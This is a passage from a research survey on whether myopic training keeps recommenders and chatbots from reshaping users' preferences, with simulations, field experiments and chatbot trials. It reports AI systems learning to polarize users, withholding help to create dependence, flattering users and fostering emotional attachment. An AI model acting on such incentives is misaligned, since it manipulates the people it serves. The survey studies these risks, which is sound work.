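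| Chance of a click on the first panda link | Readers changed, ordinary score | Pandas' score, path removed | Cats' score | Readers changed, path removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 1.38 | 0.97 | 60% |

The whole shift disappears at 0.4, but none of it does at 0.6, even though the ordinary policy gains clicks through the shift there. So the test measures how much of a shift depends on the incentive, which can be zero even when an incentive exists. That is usually the more useful number for a designer deciding whether to remove an incentive.

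It is hard to keep everything else the same, because shortening the horizon, the easiest way to remove the path, removes many other paths too. *MONA* (2025) proposes a form of myopic training supplemented by an approval score, and uses Everitt and colleagues' path test to prove that this training removes the control incentive on every state after the one immediately following an action. On a real feed, those later states include whether the user comes back. If users change less under a myopic feed, one reason may be that they see fewer posts, because training no longer rewards the feed for bringing them back.

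### Path-specific objectives

The objective that Farquhar and colleagues propose removes only the path through preferences. Let Z be the user's preferences, a the action under consideration, ā a default action and π the policy that the system expects to follow afterwards. The score of a is

U(a, π, Z_ā),

the total reward if the system takes a and continues with π while the user's preferences develop as they would have after ā. Other effects of a still count, such as making the user visit more often. Because Z_ā doesn't depend on a, the system can't raise its score by changing preferences.

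The designer has to supply Z_ā, and there are three ways to do it:

- A *policy baseline* simulates how preferences would develop under some trusted policy.
- A *state baseline* applies a rule for how preferences tend to move by themselves.
- A *fixed state* keeps preferences as they are now.

If the designer instead plugs in the preferences that the system's own actions produce, the result is the ordinary objective again.

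Such scores are much easier to calculate in a simulation than to measure on people. Suppose a clip makes someone visit more often. The score should include the clicks from the extra visits, but not the effect of the preference changes caused by seeing more clips on those visits. An experimenter would have to observe those clicks while the person's preferences developed as if the extra visits had never happened. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot identify these effects. A simulator can run the user with and without the extra visits, then combine the visits from the first run with the preferences from the second.

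### Drift on the simulated news site

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, which has ten types of user and ten types of article, again using population-based training. They ran each experiment for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds. The incentive to change users came from the outer loop, so they removed it there. They ranked the recommenders by how well each would have done if users had kept their initial interests, or had developed the interests that a default would have produced. The ranking still counted loyalty, because they thought a site may fairly win loyalty by giving good service.

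All three baselines slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slowing it slightly more. Accuracy stayed about the same, and so did the change in loyalty. None of the baselines stopped the drift, and users' interests drifted somewhat even when the recommender picked articles at random. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but increased it in the end. The researchers' explanation is that swapping eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and an accurate recommender shows a user the same topic more often.

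| Comparison | What the difference can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selection and path removed | Drift that depends on selection rewarding it | Whether the remaining drift also paid off under ordinary selection |
| Path removed and random picks | Incidental drift from matching articles to users | How much of it would occur with real readers |
| Random picks and initial interests | Drift that any exposure causes in this simulation | How interests would develop with no site at all |

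Turning these differences into percentages would be misleading because the researchers measured drift as distance from users' initial interests, which ignores direction. If random picks move a user 10 degrees one way and a trained recommender moves them 30 degrees the other way, subtracting gives 20 degrees, but the two outcomes are 40 degrees apart. The experiment also removed only an incentive that worked through selection every ten steps. A recommender whose own training counts later clicks has a more direct incentive to change users.

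### Long-horizon, myopic and penalized recommenders

Carroll and colleagues (2022) tested that more direct incentive. They trained two recommenders with the same algorithm and the same simulated users, one with a discount factor of 0.99 and the other with a discount factor of 0. In their simulation, tastes and items are both directions on a circle, and engagement is highest when the two match. Users' tastes start around 130°, but users choose more consistently, and so engage more, if their tastes are near 80° and especially near 270°. After each page of recommendations, users expect later pages to resemble it and tend to move towards tastes that would make those pages more enjoyable.

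The long-horizon recommender shifted tastes much more strongly than the myopic one. To judge the policies, the researchers evaluated the items that users chose three times: by the users' tastes at that moment (u_t), by their initial tastes (u₀), and by the tastes they would have had with random recommendations (u_t^rnd). The metric is the sum

Σ [r(x_t, u_t) + r(x_t, u₀) + r(x_t, u_t^rnd)],

where r(x_t, u) is the engagement value of the chosen item x_t to someone with tastes u. The penalized recommenders trained on this sum instead of on current engagement alone.

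| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random picks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

By the totals, the unpenalized long-horizon policy is 35% worse than the unpenalized myopic policy, which is 40% worse than the penalized long-horizon policy. The second comparison changes both the horizon and the objective. With the horizon held fixed, the unpenalized myopic policy is 25% worse than the penalized myopic policy. The penalized policies also had the advantage of being trained on the same sum used to evaluate them.

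The 35% depends heavily on the baselines. Judged by current tastes alone, the long-horizon policy is 31% *better* than the myopic one. Adding only the column for initial tastes makes it 4% worse than the myopic policy, and adding only the column for random picks makes it 17% worse. All of these figures measure engagement, not preference shift.

The same table allows a closer estimate of how much shift remains. Carroll and colleagues define the distance between two developments of taste as the difference in the chosen items' value under each. The distance from the tastes under random picks is 7.49 + 1.09 = 8.58 for the long-horizon policy and 5.71 − 2.01 = 3.70 for the myopic one. Cutting the horizon to one step leaves 43% of the distance, or 49% with initial tastes as the baseline. This comparison is cleaner than a real feed would allow, because these users always choose something and never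 leave, so a page can affect later rewards only by changing tastes. But the researchers chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they warn that not all real settings are like that, so the 43% may not hold outside this simulation.

Adding the penalty reduced the long-horizon policy's distance from 8.58 to 0.71, but the myopic policy's only from 3.70 to 3.10. With a discount factor of 0, the penalty favours items that also suit the baseline tastes at the current step, but the policy gets no credit for keeping the user's later tastes close to the baseline.

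All these figures come from training and evaluation with the simulation's true rules for how users change, which nobody knows for real users. The researchers therefore also trained a neural network on the pages and choices recorded in most of 10,000 simulated ten-step histories. The network infers tastes from choices, so someone has to specify in advance how tastes lead to choices. It still ranked the long-horizon policies correctly, but its estimates were 8.91 instead of 6.33 for the unpenalized one and 14.87 instead of 16.05 for the penalized one. It overrated the recommender that changed users most, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety check.

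### When a simulation assumes that exposure raises interest

On the simulated news site, exposure raises interest by rule, so even random picks must cause drift. The amount that remains after removing the incentive depends on an update rate that the researchers set by hand. If each article instead bored its readers a little, an accurate recommender would lower their interest in their favourite topics rather than raise it. Carroll and colleagues' network learns how users change instead of assuming it, but it learned from simulated users that also adapt to what they expect to see.

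Replacing hand-written rules with language models doesn't solve this. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users built on language models browsed a recommender that offered only action and horror films. As they browsed, they tended to rate those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages, and very different genres lower. *SimUSER* interprets this as a replication of the exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see repeatedly, but calls for validation on other data. Language models may also have learned about the effect from text, so reproducing it is weak evidence about people.

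Better data on people would help. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes records of how 160 people's preferences changed around planned life events over 13 weeks, which researchers can use to calibrate simulated users. These records are mostly useful for estimating the baseline, or how preferences change for reasons unrelated to a recommender. Researchers would still need to know how much a given post changes a person's preferences.

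### Isolating learned change at Google

Field experiments can measure that effect on real people, at least for some kinds of change. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google measured it in search advertising. They asked whether people who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads, which they call ads blindness, and whether good ads have the opposite effect. An ordinary A/B test mixes this learning with people's immediate response to a page with more ads.

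Their solution was a *post-period*, in which both groups get the same pages after months of different treatment. Suppose people who had been seeing extra ads now click 2.7% of ads and the others click 3.0%. The pages no longer differ, so the gap must come from the earlier pages' effect on people.

A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends. To follow the change as it happened, the researchers added a second group that saw the extra ads for only one day. They drew this group anew each day from a large pool of people who otherwise saw normal pages. On any given day both groups saw the extra ads, but only the first group had been seeing them for months. The researchers call this the cookie-cookie-day comparison because Google identified users by browser cookies.

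*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) tracks ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In all ten cases, users' readiness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially, at about the same learning rate. The paper attributes this change to the quality of the ads that users had previously seen or clicked, including the pages they linked to. Google gave quality more weight in its ad auction and cut the number of ads on mobile search by about half over two years.

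This design isolates the change in users but doesn't show why a system caused it. A system that counts only today's ad revenue gains nothing from ads blindness, which lowers later clicks, so the blindness it causes is incidental. Google then used its measurements to build long-term objectives for its ads system. Under such an objective, making users more willing to click raises the score, so the same kind of learned change becomes a way to increase reward.

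*Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) applies the design to LinkedIn's feed. For each ad density tested, about a million members saw it all the time, while a much larger comparison group saw it with a probability of 0.42% and otherwise saw the normal density. Over three months, a high density made members less likely to click on ads, and a low density made them more likely to. The learned effect was much smaller than the immediate one, but most of it was still growing when the researchers reported their results. Infrequent visitors took longest to adapt, so a short experiment on frequent visitors would have missed much of the change.

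### Post-periods on feeds that learn

A post-period requires both groups to see the same thing, and a personalized feed makes that difficult. Giving both groups the same algorithm is not enough if it has learned different things about them in the meantime. The sleep-reminder experiment by Luo and colleagues is a case in point, since they attribute its lasting effects mainly to the recommender's learning. They separate the feed's part from the users' part with the identity

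videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that users play.

If the videos had worked as advertising and changed users' tastes, the share that users played would have risen most in the categories closest to celebrity content. Recommendations followed that pattern but the share played did not, which favours the explanation that the feed had changed. To isolate a change in users, a platform would have to show both groups the same fixed set of posts.

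Another problem is that a post-period misses people who have left. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) warns that averages over active users can hide a fall in total engagement when a treatment drives others away. On the panda site, the post-period would test only the readers who still visit, all of whom love pandas, and not those who left at the first link.

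In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 people install a browser extension that varied both the number of ads they saw on Facebook and how well the ads suited them. Hiding 82% of the ads raised active time by only 6%, and this small effect stayed stable over 19 weeks. Replacing targeted ads with ads meant for other people reduced active time by 13% in the long run. That fits Google's finding that quality matters, but the extension was still running when the effect was measured, so the 13% combines what users had learned with their immediate reaction to irrelevant ads. Facebook's algorithm also responded to the replacements by supplying less-targeted ads.

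### Political attitudes on X

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured political attitudes, a broader kind of preference than ad clicks. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm shifted an index of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. Neither switch detectably changed partisanship or hostility between the parties.

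The researchers found that the algorithm promoted conservative content and led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following those activists after the algorithm was removed. A test that removes an incentive, or even the whole algorithm, after users have already been influenced may find no difference even if the influence was large. The path-removal test therefore needs users who are new to the system.

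Studies without new users or random assignment provide weaker evidence. *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time* (2025) examined Goodreads, a book review site that introduced its recommender in 2011, and found no clear sign that readers became more predictable afterwards. This is some evidence against Russell's prediction, but recommendations are much less prominent on Goodreads than on many other platforms.

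The experiment on X compares two ways of ordering posts, so it measures the algorithm's total effect. The shift could be a side effect of ranking posts by immediate engagement, or X could have gained from it later. To separate these explanations, a platform would have to randomly assign new users to two feeds that differ only in whether the algorithm can earn reward from changed preferences, then survey both groups or show them the same posts. None of these field experiments varied the training objective in this way.

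The same design would work for chatbots, with one model trained on ratings of single replies and another on ratings over months. Researchers would have to follow users for at least that many months. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) calls for such tracking and proposes using the results as constraints or feedback in training. If a measure of how users change were used as feedback, it would become part of the reward, and training would favour whatever changes in users raised it.

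## Which cumulative harms myopia prevents and which it leaves

Most human trials of chatbots last a few weeks, but many people use a chatbot or a feed daily for years. Changes that are negligible in one conversation may add up to a large change after a thousand. How much myopia protects users therefore depends on how these small changes accumulate and which of them it prevents.

### How small shifts add up

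Suppose each conversation with a chatbot makes a user slightly more inclined to ask it for advice instead of a friend. We can measure this inclination in standard deviations between people, so that a shift of 1 takes an average person past about 84% of the population. Each conversation adds 0.001 on average, with random noise of 0.01 because some conversations go better than others. Over N conversations, the average shifts add up in full, while independent noise partly cancels out:

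drift = N × 0.001

noise = √N × 0.01

| Conversations | Drift | Noise | Users who have moved in the direction of the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 54% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 99.9% |

At three conversations a day, a user reaches the last row in eleven months.

After one conversation, the noise is ten times as large as the drift, so nobody could tell from reading the conversation that it had an effect. An A/B test that surveyed each user once would need about 16 million users per group to detect the drift reliably. After 1,000 conversations, it would need only about 20 per group.

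Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that harms that depend on a history of use are underestimated because safety work concentrates on catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They call this "trajectory neglect" and add that gradual harms are also hard to attribute. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, their use of it may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both.

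Myopia affects only part of the drift. Write the mean shift per episode under a long-horizon objective as

b + g,

where b is the mean shift under myopic training and g is the difference that counting later rewards makes. If b is 0.0006 and g is 0.0004, users shift by 1.0 over 1,000 episodes under the long-horizon objective and by 0.6 under the myopic one. Myopia removes g, which is one reason for the mean to differ from zero. But systematic side effects can make b differ from zero too. In the simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, nearly half of the shift remained at a horizon of one step.

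### Recovery and saturation

These sums assume that every conversation has the same average effect, whatever came before it. But people may partly recover between conversations. If a user loses a fraction k of the accumulated shift x each time, then on average

next x = (1 − k)x + 0.001,

and the shift levels off at 0.001/k. With k at 1%, it stops at 0.1, a tenth of what simple addition gives for 1,000 conversations.

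Recovery may depend on time rather than the number of conversations. If users lose 1% of the accumulated shift per day, it levels off at 0.1 for someone who has one conversation a day and at 1.0 for someone who has ten. A harm could therefore be negligible for most users and large for the most frequent ones.

The shift could also saturate, with each conversation having less effect as the user approaches a ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.5 and the effect shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance, the shift after 1,000 conversations is 0.43. While use continues, saturation and recovery produce the same kind of curve. Once the user stops, recovery returns them to their old preference, but saturation alone leaves the shift in place. Google's researchers saw people's readiness to click on ads level off, which fits both explanations.

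Shifts can also reinforce each other. Li and colleagues point out that repeating an answer can make it seem more credible, and a request may become more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant. But a later reply can correct an earlier mistake. Adding up the effects of separate conversations can therefore overstate or understate the total.

### Three groups of harms

Myopia reduces a harmful shift if g is positive, but it leaves the part that comes from b. If g is negative, myopia makes the shift larger, because an objective with a longer horizon would have restrained it.

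| Effect of myopia | Harm | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented, if the three premises hold | User becomes more predictable | The system passes up clicks now to get surer ones later |
| Prevented, if the three premises hold | User becomes dependent | The system gives worse help now so that the user has to return |
| Prevented, if the three premises hold | User becomes isolated | The system gives unwelcome advice now that leads to more use later |
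| Left untouched | Tastes narrow | Items that match a taste also strengthen it |
| Left untouched | Beliefs harden | Users rate agreement highly |
| Left untouched | Skills fade | The system does work that would have been practice |
| Left untouched | Emotional reliance grows | Warm replies are pleasant at the time |
| Left untouched | People's ideas converge | One model gives many people similar suggestions |
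| Possibly worse | User regrets the use or leaves | The cost arrives after the episode |

The table sorts causes of harm, so the same harm can come from more than one group. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for help with an exercise. A clear answer gets a rating of 8. A vague one gets 6, but the student returns with two more questions and rates those replies 6 as well. The vague answer scores higher, by 18 to 8, if the objective adds up all the ratings, while the clear one scores higher if each reply is scored alone. Myopia thus prevents dependence caused by withholding help. But if the clear answer does the whole exercise, the student may learn nothing and come to depend on the chatbot anyway, which myopia does not prevent.

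### Plans that give up reward now

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a political content recommender that used Q-learning and took later rewards into account. It consistently learned to polarize users with its early recommendations, because later recommendations that matched their new views succeeded more reliably.

A system can learn this without any record of users' opinions. In an example from the same paper, Alice and Bob have identical click histories of three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos, so Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Opinions that the system can't observe therefore affect its later rewards, and its recommendations can change those opinions. Myopic training closes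 off this causal route, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that changing what the system observes can't easily remove it.

This protection has a commercial cost. Kasirzadeh and Evans also report that earlier research had found significantly higher engagement when news and social media platforms used deep reinforcement learning than when they used bandits or ordinary prediction models. A company that returned to a myopic method might lose some of that gain, even if most of it came from serving users better rather than changing them.

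### Narrower tastes

A recommender can narrow someone's tastes just by following those tastes. Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021), in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, modelled a myopic recommender that scores each item by how likely it is to interest the user, then picks items at random with a bias towards high scores. They assumed that users come to like recommended items slightly more if the items already suit them and slightly less if they don't.

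Users' preferences never settle, even with mild drift. In the simulations, the probability that a user likes an item moved towards 1 if its score was positive and towards 0 if it was negative. A stronger bias towards high scores made this effect stronger. Problematic content that was rare in the catalogue could also become common in a user's recommendations if the user had some initial liking for it.

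This is the opposite of recovery in the arithmetic above. If each episode adds 0.1% of the accumulated shift on top of the usual 0.001, the total after 1,000 episodes is about 1.7 instead of 1.0.

A company that monitors only the average across users can miss this harm completely. Suppose half of a feed's users become more interested in politics by 0.001 standard deviations per episode, and the other half become less interested by the same amount. The average interest never changes, but after 1,000 episodes the two halves are 2 standard deviations further apart.

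As on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, the drift in this model is an assumption about people, not a measurement.

### Agreement and its effects over three weeks

Li and colleagues propose investigating a hypothetical scenario in which a user repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress and offers a plausible interpretation, but across many sessions the assistant keeps endorsing the same account. Williams and colleagues found that training on single replies can favour such agreement. This can happen even though no reward depends on the user's view hardening.

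In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) measured how repeated agreement affects people. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The versions differed in how they responded to the participant's views, and none had memory of earlier conversations.

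The trial gave little sign that beliefs had hardened. The sycophantic version did not significantly affect participants' certainty about their views, their intellectual humility, or how they rated themselves against the average person, compared with the neutral version. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one conversation did make political views more extreme, or made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. The choice of comparison may explain some of this disagreement, because a chatbot that challenges users can also change their views.

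The clearer effects were on relationships. Participants preferred to seek advice from people close to them rather than from the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. Those who used the sycophantic version spent as much time with other people as before, but rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those who used the neutral one.

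These effects can't keep growing at a constant rate. Advice-seeking changed by 0.19 standard deviations over 12 sessions, or about 0.016 per session. At that rate, 1,000 sessions would produce a shift of 16 standard deviations, far more than a 7-point scale allows. The shift appeared early and persisted through the three weeks, but nobody knows how large it would be after a year.

In a further experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with all three versions, without labels, and choose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, mostly because they found that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Training on such immediate feedback would therefore favour the style that, over three weeks, left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives. This fits a systematic side effect, although the researchers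 produced the three styles with instructions and added processing, not by training on feedback. They also chose topics in which uncritical support could do harm, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary use.

### Lost skills and converging ideas

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) survey the long-run risks of chatbots trained on short-term feedback. They compare immediate benefits with possible later harms to thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. They write that such training can make these risks worse but is not their only cause.

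Loss of skill is the clearest example of a harm that can occur without a flaw in training. Someone who has a chatbot write all their code gets working code but less practice. Losing skill also changes what the person wants, because they come to need help with tasks they used to do alone. Any assistant good enough to do the work could have this effect, whether its developers trained it on single replies or on years of use. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise, but they also cite evidence that carefully designed tutoring programs improve learning. Training still matters, because a student in a hurry may rate a finished answer above a hint.

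The loss may be hard for users to notice. People need expertise to check a chatbot's work, and Denton and colleagues warn that relying on the chatbot can weaken that expertise while making users feel more competent. A user's ratings could then stay high even as the user gets worse at judging the answers.

Convergence happens across people as well as over time. Suppose 1,000 students each need an essay topic, and ten topics are equally good. If the students choose on their own, about 100 pick each topic. A chatbot that always suggests the topic with the highest average rating gives all 1,000 the same one. Every student may be satisfied, and the loss of variety is visible only when someone compares the essays. Lengthening the horizon for each student wouldn't help, because the objective still scores one student at a time.

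Denton and colleagues report growing evidence that AI makes people's creative ideas more alike. Other parts of their survey are more speculative. For example, they cite researchers who suggest that people who learn less because they can get answers on demand will also contribute less to the shared knowledge that both people and AI systems draw on. They also warn that communities may share grief and anger less if individuals turn to chatbots for comfort. Trials on individuals can't directly test these hypotheses about whole societies.

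### A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot

Emotional reliance has the most detailed experimental evidence. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot, Llama-3.1-70B, behaved like someone who wants a relationship with the user. They used a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken a trait. They trained the vector on pairs of warm, personal replies and cold, formal ones.

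The researchers set the dose by multiplying the vector by a number λ, which was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The chatbot was warmest and most sociable at 1, and coldest and most formal at −1. At 0 it behaved as Llama normally does. In simulated tests, a user who asked the chatbot to change its style could override ordinary instructions much more easily than they could override the vector.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey a month later. Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned the dose, whether the conversations were about emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. The table compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones in the four-week trial, on scales from 0 to 100.

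| Measure | Difference, positive minus negative doses |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| User feels understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| User is sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| User relies on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| User sees the chatbot as more a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| User intends to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

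Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of 0.5. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28.

Relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, a month later. Participants came to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by 1.9 points per week on average, and slightly faster at higher doses. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern that psychologists know from addiction. But most of the rise came in the last week, when participants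 were about to lose access to the chatbot, so it may partly reflect the end of the trial.

The researchers also classified participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. In 23% of them, wanting rose while liking fell. The researchers estimated that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When they compared relationship-seeking versions on emotional topics with relationship-avoiding versions on policy, the estimate was one more for every 11. But the classification depends only on the direction of each trend, so it can include people whose feelings barely changed.

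The dose had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. The trial shows that a chatbot's behaviour can shift what people want from AI, but not that this shift harmed their health within a month.

A single session had no detectable effect on people's intentions to seek AI companionship a month later. People may recover from one exposure, or a lasting change may require repetition. Either would explain why a test of one conversation can miss the effects of a month of conversations.

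Kirk and colleagues point out that training on single interactions captures relationship-seeking when it is most appealing. Such training would tend to reinforce relationship-seeking because of its 11-point lead in the first session, and the attachment would then be a side effect. However, the researchers set the dose by hand, so the trial doesn't show how much relationship-seeking such training produces. The vector also made the model more sycophantic. In pre-trial tests, its average sycophancy score rose from 37% at the lowest dose (−1.5) to 89% at the highest (1.5), so some of the effects may come from flattery rather than warmth.

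### Effects of training and effects of use

Some shifts may come from talking to any competent chatbot, however its developers trained it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the chatbot's behaviour caused the differences between doses, but changes that occurred at every dose may come from using a chatbot at all or from taking part in a study for a month.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of use instead in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. In a trial run with OpenAI, 981 people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to talk to about personal issues.

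| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The group with non-personal topics also used ChatGPT daily for a month but hardly changed, so the shift in the others depended on what people talked about.

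*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) treats this trial as the most direct evidence that ordinary chatbot use can redirect people from human support without any special emotional design. That conclusion is slightly too strong if it means training played no part.

ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, so its replies may have been warmer and more validating than those of a model without that training. Shi and colleagues found that people whose feelings the model validated more often were more likely to choose an AI afterwards. But people who share more problems also tend to receive more validation, so this correlation doesn't show how much the model's style contributed to their choice.

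In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues had people discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either a chatbot or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The effect held whether people had initially wanted an AI or a human. This gap after one conversation is larger than the change over a month in the longer trial. The questions and comparisons differ, but this is another sign that the effects of separate conversations don't simply add up.

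A change in stated preference also doesn't have to make someone's life worse. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same 28-day trial for loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. It found no significant effects of the assigned topics or of using voice instead of text. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

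Longer studies are rarer and harder to interpret. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their average self-assessed dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20. Over the same period, their stated motivation to use AI declined, as did their positive and negative attitudes towards it. This resembles the split between wanting and liking, but average dependence stayed near the bottom of the scale. The study had no comparison group, so the rise could also reflect better models or employers increasingly expecting people to use AI.

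### Costs that a longer objective would count

Myopia can make a harm worse if the harm later reduces the system's reward. Suppose a video app can show a viewer a cliffhanger at 1 a.m. with a 60% chance of a click, or a calmer clip with a 50% chance. The cliffhanger keeps the viewer awake, and the next day they are tired and make 0.3 fewer clicks on average. Training on single clips favors the cliffhanger, with 0.6 expected clicks to 0.5. An objective that included the next day would favor the calmer clip, because the cliffhanger's expected total would fall to 0.3. The same applies to clickbait that erodes readers' trust in a site.

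The longer objective protects the viewer here only because tiredness reduces clicks. If tired people clicked more, the longer objective would favour the cliffhanger even more strongly than the myopic one does.

An experiment by Bhagat and colleagues may be a real example of content that reduces later engagement. On a large video platform, they ranked videos with borderline nudity lower for users who consistently saw a lot of them, and overall engagement rose by 2%. The old ranking may have missed a delayed effect of these videos, or it may simply have overestimated how much the users liked them.

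The evidence suggests that a somewhat longer horizon would not have stopped training from favouring relationship-seeking chatbots. Their lead in engagement shrank over the month, so feedback from the first session exaggerated their appeal. But they were still ahead in the twentieth session, and training on a full month of engagement ratings would have favoured them too. If the lead had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have disappeared about a dozen sessions later. Even then, an objective that rewarded people's intention to come back might have favoured these chatbots, because they increased that intention.

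## What a longer horizon fixes and which incentives it restores

An obvious remedy for incidental harm is to credit each action with rewards further into the future, so that a feed that loses a reader's trust also loses the reward from that reader's later clicks. But a longer horizon makes premise 2 of the argument for myopia false, because changes in users then affect the rewards credited to the actions that caused them.

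### Three effects of the horizon

Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways in which the horizon matters. One is that it affects which kinds of influence are possible. With a longer horizon, a system can learn slower ways to influence users during training, and it can still learn all the faster ones.

A longer horizon also gives influence more time to make up an initial loss, such as the one from Bob's first conspiracy video. Under the conditions of Theorem 1, influence always produces a net gain once the horizon is long enough.

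The remaining effect of a longer horizon is to discourage influence on users. Some changes in users increase reward now but reduce it by more later, and only a longer horizon includes that loss.

A numerical example in their appendix combines all three. A system can leave a user alone for a reward of 1 per step, or commit to influencing them. Changing the user takes two steps, each with a reward of −10. The reward is then 9 on the third step, 8 on the fourth, and continues to fall by 1 per step.

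| Steps counted | Leave alone | Influence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10, with no change in the user yet | Leave alone |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Leave alone |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Leave alone |

Lengthening the horizon from five steps to ten would introduce the influence, but lengthening it further to twenty would remove it. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and no even one, though they expect real cases to switch only a few times.

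### Clickbait at different horizons

Their main example of a delayed loss is a recommender that chooses between ordinary news and clickbait. Clickbait gets more engagement from a user who trusts the feed, but it leaves the user disillusioned. These payoffs are illustrative and lead to the same choices as theirs. With a trusting user, a news story earns 10 and clickbait earns 12. With a disillusioned user, news earns 5 and clickbait earns 0. Once disillusioned, the user stays that way.

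| Posts counted | Clickbait first, then news | News throughout | News, with clickbait as the last post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 17 | 20 | 22 |
| 3 | 22 | 30 | 32 |

At a horizon of one, the feed shows clickbait first. It then earns only 5 per post from the disillusioned user, so ten posts earn 57 in total, while ten news posts would have earned 100. The user's loss of trust is an incidental shift. At any longer horizon, the best plan shows news first.

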